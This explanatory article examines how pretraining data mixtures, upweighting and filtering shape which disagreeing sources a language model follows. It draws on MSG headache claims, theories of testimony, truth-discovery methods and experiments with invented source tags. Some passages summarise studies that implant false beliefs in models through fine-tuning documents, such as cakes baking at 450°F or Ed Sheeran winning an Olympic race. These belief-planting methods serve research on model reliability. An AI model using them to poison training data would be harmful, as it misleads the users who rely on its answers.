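# How pretraining data mixtures shape which sources a language model believes

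## What it means for a language model to trust a source

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing writing, most of it from the web. That writing comes from encyclopedias, forums, news sites, journals and governments, which often contradict one another. Developers choose how much of the training text comes from each kind of source, mostly for reasons other than influencing which sources the model follows. Researchers have begun to ask whether those shares affect which source a model follows when sources disagree.

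Sources differ on whether monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer common in restaurant and packaged food, gives people headaches. An encyclopedia entry will call this a popular misconception and cite blinded trials, in which participants do not know whether their food contains MSG. In one trial from 2000, researchers tested 130 people who reported being sensitive to MSG, and two of them reacted in all four rounds of testing. On the Straight Dope message board, posters in the thread *MSG headaches* describe their own headaches. One gets a throbbing pain that starts about an hour after eating MSG and lasts three or four hours. Another asks whether the restaurant uses MSG at all. Mayo Clinic's *What is MSG?* (2025) reports that researchers have found no clear proof of a link, but that some people may have short-term reactions, which they can prevent by avoiding MSG.

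What will a model answer if its training text includes all three?

### How text becomes an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training loss measures how badly the model predicted. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to slightly reduce the loss on the same text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of text in the corpus, and notes that a real corpus inevitably contains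 errors and half-truths.

That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten documents in the corpus pose the headache question in identical words. Seven are forum posts that continue with "yes", two are medical pages that continue with "possibly", and one is an encyclopedia entry that continues with "no". If the model cannot tell the documents apart, it minimizes its loss on that token by matching these proportions, giving 70% to "yes", 20% to "possibly" and 10% to "no", for an average loss of 0.80. A model that put 90% on "no" and split the rest evenly between the other two answers would have an average loss of 2.71, however good the encyclopedia's evidence is.

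Usually, though, documents do differ. A web address, a username or just the way doctors write can give away where a text comes from, and anything that does so is a source cue. A model that picks up the cue can predict "yes" in forum posts and "no" in encyclopedia entries, and its loss on this token falls almost to zero. So training rewards learning who writes what. The ideal prediction then has the form

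$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_{\text{sources}} P(\text{source} \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{source, text so far})$$

A real model only approximates this formula, and it also carries over what it learned from related sentences. The difficulty is that a bare question typed into a chat window supplies almost no cue, so the weight on each source has to come from how often similarly worded questions appear in that kind of source. Developers influence this through the data mixture, the share of pretraining text that each kind of source contributes.

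Pretraining mixtures vary widely in how much text they take from each kind of source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Most of the rest is code and mathematics. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a far smaller mixture for its research models, about 60 billion tokens, with 11.9% from Reddit, 8.8% from news, and 6.0% from Wikipedia, which is well over a hundred times the share in *Olmo 3*.

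The entry for web pages leaves out most of what matters for MSG. Olmo 3's developers divided their web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and set the proportions by topic and tier, so a forum thread and a hospital page on the same subject could be grouped together. Their quality score comes from a classifier they trained to pick out text resembling chat data and explanations from a Reddit forum, so it probably measures clarity of explanation better than accuracy.

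Upweighting a source means raising its share of the training data. The supply of encyclopedia text is limited, so developers often upweight it by repeating it. If the model sees the encyclopedia entry six times instead of once, the ideal answer in the invented example moves from 10% "no" to 40%. Six is a realistic number. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents a corpus of openly licensed text, lists six passes over a collection of scientific papers, one over court decisions and a quarter of a pass over a library of biodiversity literature. Olmo 3's developers allowed up to seven copies of the best web pages.

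The number of times a model sees a source depends on the source's size and share of the mixture, and on the length of the training run. If a source has 100 million tokens and makes up 10% of the training data, the model sees it once in a billion-token run and a hundred times in a 100-billion-token run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines this difference as a reason why small experiments on mixtures predict large training runs badly.

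Filtering removes documents or whole websites before training. Removing the forum from the example leaves a mix of two-thirds "possibly" and one-third "no". Most real filtering is less precise. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, discarded 84.6% of them using rules about spam, adult content, length and language, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion.

Researchers test the effect of any of these choices with an ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models with one ingredient changed or removed. For MSG, they would train one model with the forum and one without, then ask both the same question. Developers often run ablations for other purposes. Olmo 3's developers trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures and fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture. They used it to pick the mixture with the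 best predicted results on tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering, not to measure which source a model believes when sources disagree.

### Three measurements that share a name

Researchers use "trust" and its near-synonyms for at least three things, and they measure each one differently.

Uptake is the degree to which a model answers as if a claim from its training text were true, without being given a document to consult. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, call this internalising a claim. In their example, a model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will tell someone who wants to visit the tower to go to Rome. They train a model on a set of statements, ask it new questions that depend on them, and count the answers that exactly match a correct one. Training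 loss cannot replace this test, because in their experiments a model took up statements from one invented source more than those from another, although its training losses on the two were essentially identical.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test models with tasks further removed from a claim's original wording. They train a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A similar test for MSG could ask for a dinner menu for a guest prone to headaches and check whether the model leaves MSG out.

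Source preference concerns documents in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, show a model two tables about a fictional person, place or product that disagree on one fact, and ask which answer, A or B, is right. They record the probability of A twice, once with the tables unlabelled (C) and once with a source named for each table (C′). The preference is the difference:

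$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Suppose answer A gets 55% when the tables are unlabelled. If it gets 70% when table A is attributed to a government registry and table B to a social media user, the preference for the registry is 15 points. Subtracting the unlabelled score removes any preference for the answer itself. Schuster and colleagues also run every pair in both orders, because models favour whatever is in a particular position. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) run a similar test with real names. They attribute two equivalent versions of a news story to two outlets and ask which version shows higher journalistic standards.

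A credibility rating is the answer a model gives when someone asks how reliable a source is. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of 2,302 news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate news sites. Ratings are easy to collect, but they may not be a reliable guide to the other two quantities.

Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably show which source it will favour when choosing. Schuster and colleagues compared 13 models' direct credibility ratings with their choices, across 15 contrasts between sources. In 139 of the 195 cases, the ratings favoured the same side as the choices, but more strongly. In 38 cases, about a fifth, they significantly favoured the opposite side. Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-4.1-Mini, a small OpenAI model. When asked directly, it seemed to favour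 news sources with fewer followers, but when choosing between stories it gave more weight to higher follower counts.

Uptake can differ from both. *Negation Neglect* trained models on documents that say the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics but repeatedly warn that the story is false. A model recognises the claim as false when the documents are in its prompt, but after training on them it answers as if Sheeran had won. Across a set of such invented claims, the average rate of answers consistent with the false claim rose from 2.5% to 88.6% in one large model. According to a press report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website.

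Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of adding credibility to false documents rather than removing it. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, fictional, or absent, and the model adopted the false claims at about the same rate in each case. Replacing technical language with lay language lowered that rate on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Both sets of experiments used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, on many documents that all supported the same claim. The results could well be different for pretraining on a corpus whose sources disagree.

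A plausible reason for the mismatch is that a model probably learns Mayo Clinic's reputation from text about the clinic and learns about MSG from text about MSG, whoever wrote it. A developer could raise the clinic's rating by adding a thousand articles praising it, none of which mention MSG or headaches. For a source preference to appear, the model must also apply the clinic's reputation to a claim in the prompt, and the training loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

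### The causal chain and what interferes with it

The claim that mixtures shape trust means that the mixture affects what a model associates with each source and each claim, and that these associations affect its answers. If its answers then tend to favour one source's claims over another's without anyone having told it to, the model shows implicit deference. This pattern is fairly easy to observe but much harder to trace back to the mixture, because several other things also produce it.

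Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is the most obvious of them. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same pretrained Llama model from Meta. Meta had tuned one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had tuned the other on reasoning text from its R1 model. The two models had markedly different source preferences despite sharing a pretraining mixture. Khan and colleagues also found that models with strong preferences rank sources in similar orders. They suggest shared web data as a possible reason but did not test it.

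Retrieval also affects which sources an assistant cites. Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a citation of Mayo Clinic may reflect the search engine's ranking as much as the model's own preference. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that assistants differ in how credible their cited sources are. On average, 86% of the sources Perplexity cited were credible and 0.7% were non-credible, while GPT-4o had the highest rate of non-credible sources on the war in Ukraine. To test the effect of pretraining, researchers have to turn search off or use a fixed set of documents.

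Websites also copy each other's text. Beacon Health System's *Monosodium glutamate, also called MSG* (2025) reproduces most of Mayo Clinic's answer of the same title word for word, and the answer itself does not mention Mayo Clinic. Beacon adds a line under the title saying that MSG "can cause headache and other symptoms in some people", which is rather firmer than the text below it. Another site carries the same text with a Mayo label on top. Removing Mayo Clinic's website from a corpus would therefore leave its claims in. Removing duplicates does not solve this. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-identical pages. That page could as easily be Beacon's, and a model would then learn Mayo Clinic's answer under Beacon's name.

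Finally, a model can give a false answer that it did not learn from any source. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to some errors even if the text had none. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports attempts to trace models' false answers to pretraining corpora. In one case, about 72% of the non-existent software packages that a model named did occur in the corpus, but for false claims connecting two people, the two names rarely occurred in the same document. A model's answer that MSG causes headaches may come from a forum, but the answer alone does not prove it.

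### Trust as behaviour

"Trust" in a language model is shorthand for a pattern in its answers. Between people, trusting a source usually means taking its word as a reason to believe something, and philosophers of testimony disagree about when that is justified. None of the measurements above requires a model to have reasons or beliefs in that sense. Schuster and colleagues hold that models implicitly learn the human judgments of credibility present in their training data, but that this does not give models preferences of their own.

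Slocum and colleagues define "belief" by testing whether the model uses a claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles that for true statements. These tests can give conflicting results. One of their models, trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, the same model correctly identified the law as false.

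## What theories of testimony predict about learning from mixed text

Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about when a person has good reason to believe testimony, meaning what someone else says. Their theories are about people and give different advice on what to do when sources disagree. Some of that advice can also be used to calculate how a model would answer if it had learned how reliable its sources are, and how it would answer if it had learned only how often each answer occurs.

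### Trust by default or by evidence

David Hume held that trust in testimony needs evidence. In "Of Miracles" (1748, IntraText edition), he writes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", meaning the evidence of experience. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes Hume as saying that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert adds that most philosophers on both sides of the later dispute agree that people learn a great deal from testimony, though they disagree about how and when.

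The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces reductionism back to Hume. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. They argue that if positive reasons weren't required, it would be fine to believe an anonymous blogger as long as nothing counted against the post.

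Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody can collect it. Checking what Alice said may require Bill's word, and checking Bill may require Carly's, so the listener reasons in a circle or never finishes checking. Local reductionists ask only for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion. But young children have had no time to check up on their parents, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger. Most people think the child and the traveller are entitled to believe what they hear.

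Anti-reductionists, beginning with Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, hold that a listener may believe what a speaker says unless there is a reason not to. Reid compared testimony with perception and thought that humans naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to. Critics say this view permits gullibility. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and describes tigers eating some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to believe the notebook or to doubt it, and the critics think believing it would be irrational.

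A child has better ways to check testimony than a model that learns only from text. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that a young child can see the cat or toy a speaker is talking about, and can see that the speaker sees it too. This early experience may give the child evidence that people usually know what they are talking about. Apart from claims a model could work out for itself, such as arithmetic, a text corpus offers little to check testimony against except more testimony. By a strict reductionist standard, the model could hardly ever have grounds to trust what it reads.

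Anti-reductionism has a different problem, because its default trust in testimony covers encyclopedias and forums alike. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. The listener has some reason to believe each speaker but cannot believe both, so the choice depends on what the listener can find out about them. For mixed text, both reductionists and anti-reductionists need an account of how to learn who is reliable.

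### Whether training text is testimony at all

Theories of testimony might not apply to language models, since the people who wrote the forum posts were not addressing one. Coady's definition supports this objection because it requires a competent speaker to offer a statement as evidence and direct it to people who need evidence on an open question. Several philosophers also hold the assurance view, that a listener's reason to believe comes partly from the speaker's personal guarantee. Only the person addressed receives that guarantee, so a model trained on forum posts does not.

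Lackey replies with an example about an eavesdropper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Her belief seems no less reasonable than yours, although your friend guaranteed nothing to her. Lackey therefore distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires an intention to inform, from hearer testimony, which requires only a hearer who reasonably takes the words to convey information.

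A model in pretraining is in effect an eavesdropper. How strongly a post supports a claim depends on how much more often people write such posts when the claim is true than when it is false, and that ratio does not depend on the intended reader. So the objection counts against the idea that writers vouch for their claims to a model, but not against treating their text as evidence. A more serious problem is that Evelyn knows the friend, whereas a model often gets a post without its username or the rest of the thread and may be unable to tell a sincere report from a joke.

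### Choosing between sources that disagree

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways for a layperson to decide between experts who disagree. One is to try to settle the issue directly, which is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. The other is to assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use.

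A novice deciding which expert to believe can compare the experts' arguments. The novice usually cannot check technical premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns against relying on a quick and polished delivery, since a coached witness can have that without knowing much. A novice can also consider whether further experts agree, and how people who know the field appraise each expert, including through degrees and professional accreditation. Prejudice can distort these appraisals and deny speakers the credit they deserve, which philosophers call testimonial injustice.

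Interests and biases matter too. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when nonprofit organisations sponsored them, compared with 5% when drug companies did.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. He argues that novices can use this evidence even if they can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, because a statement they can't assess at one time can be easy to check later. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to look up and check. A person who keeps getting such things right probably has some special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea how it works.

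A large corpus contains traces of all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence. On whether MSG causes headaches, it would include arguments about blinded trials, authors' credentials, funding disclosures, and old claims that later studies confirmed or refuted. A model could in principle learn from these which sources to follow, but it may not. Agreement is the easiest of the five for a model to pick up, and also one of the easiest to misread.

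### What agreement is worth

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), describe a source by two probabilities. The source reports a claim with probability *p* if the claim is true and with probability *q* if it is false. For a source that answers at random, *p* equals *q*. For a perfect truth-teller, *q* is zero. They measure reliability as 1 − *q*/*p*, which runs from 0 for the random source to 1 for the truth-teller. If *n* independent sources of equal reliability all report the same claim, and its probability beforehand was *h*, their formula reduces to

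$$P(\text{claim} \mid n \text{ reports}) = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)(q/p)^n}$$

It is easier to use as odds, because each independent report multiplies the odds by *p*/*q*. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers at the start. An encyclopedia that is right 90% of the time gives its answer odds of 9 to 1. A forum post from someone who is right 60% of the time gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, but six independent posts that agree give 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. If the encyclopedia has one answer and the six posts have the other, the posts' answer has a probability of about 56%, but with only five posts the encyclopedia's answer would be more likely.

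The posts must be independent for this to work. Bovens and Hartmann call a source independent if it learns about a fact only by observing that fact. They illustrate this with a murder case. One witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but that means little if the witnesses had a chance to confer, or if two of them inferred their parts from the jacket.

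Goldman gives a proof for the case of copying, with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the guru's statement of a claim H, and Y a follower's. Together they multiply the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If a follower always agrees with the guru, both probabilities in the second fraction equal 1, so the follower's statement adds no evidence. The same holds if the follower agrees only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not the guru is right. Six copies of one forum post therefore count as evidence of 1.5 to 1 rather than 11 to 1, and the odds now favor the encyclopedia's claim by 6 to 1.

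Most real agreement lies between these cases. Suppose five people read a post, and each has an 80% chance of repeating it if it is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the post is true by about 1.14, and if all five repeat it, the six posts together are worth about 2.9 to 1. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for caution about the principle is that people often choose whom to repeat. If they pick out true posts better than chance, their repetition is some evidence, and Goldman's own formula gives it weight.

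The encyclopedia might also deserve special status as an authority. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons for belief, a view called preemption. Someone who accepts the encyclopedia as an authority would then keep the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of its answer, however many forum posts disagreed. Lackey objects that a person could then be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inherently inferior to men. She treats an authority's word as a very strong reason that is combined with the others, as multiplying the odds does. With six independent posts against the encyclopedia, the two views give opposite answers. A model that followed preemption would be easy to recognise, because adding more independent forum posts would not change its answer.

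### Learning how reliable a source is

So far the 90% and the 60% have been given, but a learner has to estimate them. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish two ways to do this. The learner can compare a source's past statements with what turned out to be true, or judge the source by whether it agrees with what the learner already believes.

With checked outcomes, the calculation is simple. The simulated learners in their paper start with an expected reliability of two-thirds, which is equivalent to an imaginary record of two right answers and one wrong. Adding *s* real successes and *f* real failures gives

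$$\text{estimated reliability} = \frac{2 + s}{3 + s + f}$$

If every source starts with an assumed two right answers and one wrong one, an encyclopedia that then gets 25 right and 2 wrong scores 27/30, or 90%. A forum that gets 10 right and 7 wrong scores 12/20, or 60%. One more mistake would lower the encyclopedia's score to 87%. A single answer changes the score less as the record grows.

Learners judge sources less well when they can't check claims against outcomes. Merdes and colleagues examine another model by Bovens and Hartmann, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. A learner using this model loses trust in a source that reports a surprising truth and gains trust in one that repeats a popular error. Suppose the learner gives a claim a 10% probability, thinks the source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and expects an unreliable source to affirm the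 claim half the time. When the source affirms the claim, its probability rises to 25%, but the probability that the source is reliable falls to 17%. If the learner had started at 90% for the claim, the same report would have raised the probability that the source is reliable to 64%.

Merdes and colleagues then ran simulations in which learners received ten reports from one source, at every level of accuracy from always wrong to always right. Learners that revised their trust in this way ended up about as accurate as a learner whose trust never changed. They recognised a consistently wrong source only if they started out knowing how often claims of that kind were true, and even then only in some conditions. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading models allows a learner to work out a source's reliability without a record of past outcomes.

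A learner with many sources has more to go on, because each source's claims can be checked against everyone else's. Methods that do this are known as truth discovery, and a well-known example comes from Google. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, set out to score websites by the correctness of their facts instead of by their popularity. The basic method that they build on gives every source *s* an accuracy *A*, initially 0.8, and alternates between two steps. It first computes how probable each answer *v* to a question is, given which sources support it:

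$$P(v) \propto \prod_{s \text{ gives } v} A_s \times \prod_{s \text{ gives another answer}} \frac{1 - A_s}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of possible false answers. The method then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeats both steps until the numbers converge.

An invented example shows how this can overturn a majority. Two forums say that MSG causes headaches, and an encyclopedia says that it does not. With each source's accuracy initially set at 0.8, the odds favor the forums' answer by 4 to 1. All three also answer nine other questions, which many other sites answer too. Suppose those sites' claims make the encyclopedia's nine answers 99% probable on average, and each forum's nine answers 50% probable. Averaged over all ten questions, the encyclopedia's accuracy becomes 0.91 and each forum's 0.53. In the next round, the odds favor the encyclopedia's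 answer by about 8 to 1, without any new claims about MSG.

The full Google system also has to account for its own extraction errors. In one example, five programs extract Barack Obama's nationality from eight webpages. Four pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two give no nationality, but some of the programs make mistakes, so the two countries tie at 12 extractions each. The system estimates the reliability of the programs as well as the pages, so it can attribute many of the "Kenya" results to extraction errors.

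Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million webpages. They checked 100 high-scoring websites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's prominence based on links. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. Forums often scored low on trustworthiness as well. On Yahoo Answers, for instance, the system found the claim that the Welsh actor Catherine Zeta-Jones is from New Zealand.

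The system has two weaknesses that matter for language models. If it relies only on agreement between sources, it can accept a mistake that many of them share, so it helps to start from some facts known to be right. When Dong and colleagues set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a database of facts, the system's error roughly halved, though they also measured the error against Freebase. The basic method also assumes that sources are independent, and in 2015 Dong and colleagues had no way to detect copying across billions of pages.

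### A learner that only counts

Nothing in pretraining tells a model to estimate any of these accuracies. As in the earlier example of the ten documents, its best prediction for a question without source cues is the frequency of each answer in the corpus. For a claim A, that is

$$P(A) = \frac{\sum w\,d\,a}{\sum w\,d}$$

The sums run over the sources. For each source, *w* is its share of the training tokens, *d* is the density of statements on this question in its text relative to the other sources, and *a* is the fraction of those statements that assert A.

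Let A be the claim that MSG does not cause headaches, and suppose only two sources discuss it. An encyclopedia makes up 2% of the mixture, has a density of 1 and always asserts A. A forum makes up 20%, has a density of 0.3 and asserts A in 30% of its statements. The calculation is

$$P(A) = \frac{0.02 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0.3 \times 0.3}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.038}{0.080} = 0.475$$

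Tripling the encyclopedia's share raises this to 0.65, and halving the forum's share instead raises it to 0.58. Either change makes A the more likely answer. The rest of the mixture has no effect, because text that never mentions the question has a density of zero.

A prompt that resembles one of the sources changes the result, because each source's term must also be multiplied by the probability that the source produces text in the prompt's style. If a style is ten times as likely in one source as in the other, the probabilities of A are as follows.

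| Mixture | Neutral prompt | Forum-style prompt | Encyclopedia-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.475 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Encyclopedia tripled | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Forum halved | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.91 |

As the prompt's style becomes more typical of the forum, the answer approaches 0.3, the forum's rate, whatever the mixture. Tripling the encyclopedia text gains 17.5 points with a neutral prompt but only about 4 with a forum-style one. A developer who tested a model trained on the new mixture only with formally worded questions could easily overestimate how well it would answer people who type as they do on forums.

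Wording can change a model's answers. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave early language models pairs of fill-in-the-blank sentences that expressed the same fact in different words, such as "premiered" and "originally aired" for a television series. BERT-large, one of the most consistent models, gave matching answers for 61% of the pairs. This is only weak support for the formula, because today's models are far more capable and the experiment did not test whether different wordings made a model draw on different sources.

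For this learner, upweighting a source adds votes for its claims without changing any estimate of its reliability. A learner that estimated reliability and recognised repeated documents as copies would not change its answer, because the copies, like the guru's followers, add no evidence. The repetition may still improve the model's answers, since the developer presumably chose the encyclopedia because it is good. In Goldman's terms, the developer has appraised the source and passed on that appraisal as extra votes, but the extra votes also count on questions the encyclopedia gets wrong.

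Learning to predict text could still teach a model which sources are reliable. If claims in encyclopedias tend to recur in textbooks, news reports and later corrections, and claims in forums do not, then a model that generalises more from encyclopedias will predict the rest of the corpus better. The training loss would then reward something like truth discovery, even though nobody designed it to. How strong this reward is compared with the reward for matching the frequency of claims is an empirical question.

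### How to tell the two learners apart

Upweighting the encyclopedia would make a frequency matcher give its answer more often, but it would have the same effect on a reliability learner that counted the copies as independent statements. That increase alone would therefore not show which kind of learner the model is.

A better experiment would keep the statements on the test question fixed and vary how accurate the sources are on other questions. Suppose two invented sources make opposite claims about MSG, and each claim appears equally often. On hundreds of unrelated questions, which other documents in the corpus also answer, one source is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In a second corpus, these accuracy rates are swapped. The researcher trains one model on each corpus and asks both models about MSG in wording that neither source uses.

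A frequency matcher gives each answer 50% in both corpora because its formula does not include the sources' records on other questions. A learner that estimates reliability and treats each source as a single witness gives the better source's answer odds of 9 to 1.5, or about 86%, and favors the other answer when the sources' records are swapped. Experiments in which models learn from invented source tags come close to this design.

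If the question carries one source's tag or style, a frequency matcher will also follow that source, so a difference between sources would prove nothing. The researcher should also assign writing styles at random, in case a model already associates formal prose with accuracy. The unrelated questions should cover different subjects from the confirmed claims, because a model that has seen one source's claims about food additives confirmed elsewhere may have learned about additives rather than about the source. A result between 50% and 86% would suggest that the model counts statements but gives more weight to sources with a better record.

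## Experiments that teach a model which of two invented sources is reliable

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this design and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They invented two sources, made one always right and the other always wrong, and tested whether a model then absorbed new claims more readily from the reliable one. They reasoned that a model might learn to absorb more from Wikipedia than from the anonymous forum 4chan, because a Wikipedia article helps it predict many other documents and a 4chan post probably helps less.

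### One stage to build a record, one to test it

Each claim in the experiment is a short definition that links a famous person's random alias, such as "xyz", to a name. The definition starts with a tag, a random six-character string that stands for a source. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that the source "qwerty" identifies xyz as Cleopatra. Because the tags are random, the model cannot have learned anything about either source in pretraining.

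In stage 1, the model trains on definitions of aliases and on question-answer pairs about the same aliases. If a definition with the reliable tag identifies xyz as Cleopatra, the answers describe xyz as a queen. If a definition with the unreliable tag identifies abc as Socrates, the answers describe someone else, who lived in the UK. Each definition and each question is a separate document, so the model can use a definition to answer a question only if it has already stored the definition.

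In stage 2, the model trains on definitions of new aliases. Both tags appear, but there are no questions, so nothing confirms or contradicts the definitions. Absorbing one source's definitions more than the other's does not lower the training loss at this stage. Only the tag links a new definition to its source's record in stage 1.

For their main experiment, the researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models. They took 4,000 popular figures from a database of notable people and wrote six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced exact dates with centuries or decades, since a birth date of 20 July 356 BC would identify Alexander the Great without any definition. They then randomly divided the people into eight groups.

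| Group | People | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag, stage 1 | 1,000 | Definitions, and answers that fit them |
| Unreliable tag, stage 1 | 1,000 | Definitions, and answers that contradict them |
| Alias without definition, stage 1 | 400 | Questions and answers only |
| Real name, stage 1 | 400 | Questions and answers only |
| Reliable tag, stage 2 | 320 | Definitions only |
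| Unreliable tag, stage 2 | 320 | Definitions only |
| Unfamiliar tag, stage 2 | 320 | Definitions only |
| Unseen alias | 240 | Nothing |

The model made 20 passes through the stage 1 text and 10 through the stage 2 text. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new tags and aliases and a new division of the people, so a quirk of one string could not explain a consistent difference.

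Suppose that in stage 2 a definition with the reliable tag identifies the alias bgn as Charles Darwin. The researchers later ask when bgn was born. No training text gives the correct answer, "19 century", for bgn, so the model has to use the definition to connect bgn to Darwin and its pretraining knowledge to connect Darwin to his century. Another definition, with the unreliable tag, identifies the alias qwe as Marie Curie. If the model answers that qwe was a scientist, it is probably using the definition, and if it answers "king", it is not.

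The researchers count an answer as correct if it fits the person named in the definition, whichever tag the definition carries, so a lower score for the unreliable tag means the model absorbed less from the definitions with that tag. The model can get some answers right by guessing, especially on gender, and its score on aliases it has never seen shows how often that happens.

### What the model took up

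After stage 1, the model answered held-out questions about aliases more accurately when the alias had a reliable definition than when it had no definition. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none. It had learned some of the false definitions, even though five training answers about each alias contradicted them.

In stage 2, the model learned more from text with the reliable tag than from text with the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and researchers usually use a purpose-built algorithm to produce it. The best-known one, MAML, searches for starting parameters from which further training will generalise well. In this experiment, ordinary training in stage 1 produced such a starting point, although it wasn't designed to.

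A learner that only counted claims and ignored tags would have shown no gap, so the result is evidence that models can learn something about how reliable sources are. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small, though statistically significant. After a thousand confirmed definitions from the reliable source and a thousand refuted ones from the other, the previous section's ideal learner, which updates on checked outcomes, would estimate their accuracy at 99.9% and 0.2%, respectively. It would then accept almost everything from the reliable source and almost nothing from the other.

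The researchers also asked for the name directly, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" Scores were lower overall, but the gap between the two tags was larger and appeared with all four wordings they tried.

In the same test, the 320 definitions with an unfamiliar tag led to more correct names than those with the reliable tag. If the model had only learned to trust one source and distrust the other, a source with no record should have come somewhere in between. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. One possibility, which they did not test, is that having already seen the reliable tag in front of a thousand other names interfered with the model's learning of new ones. The unreliable tag had the same history, so interference would not explain the gap between it and the reliable tag. When the researchers trained on the text of both stages mixed together,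 the reliable tag did lead to more correct names than the unfamiliar one.

### When a source's record outweighs the evidence

In the experiments described so far, the tags marked reliability perfectly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran versions in which the reliable tag is right about a fraction α of its aliases in stage 1 and the unreliable tag is right about 1 − α. At α = 50%, the tags carry no information, and the model ignored them. It relied more on definitions that matched the training answers than on those that did not. As α rose, so did the difference between how much the model relied on definitions with the reliable tag and on those with the unreliable tag.

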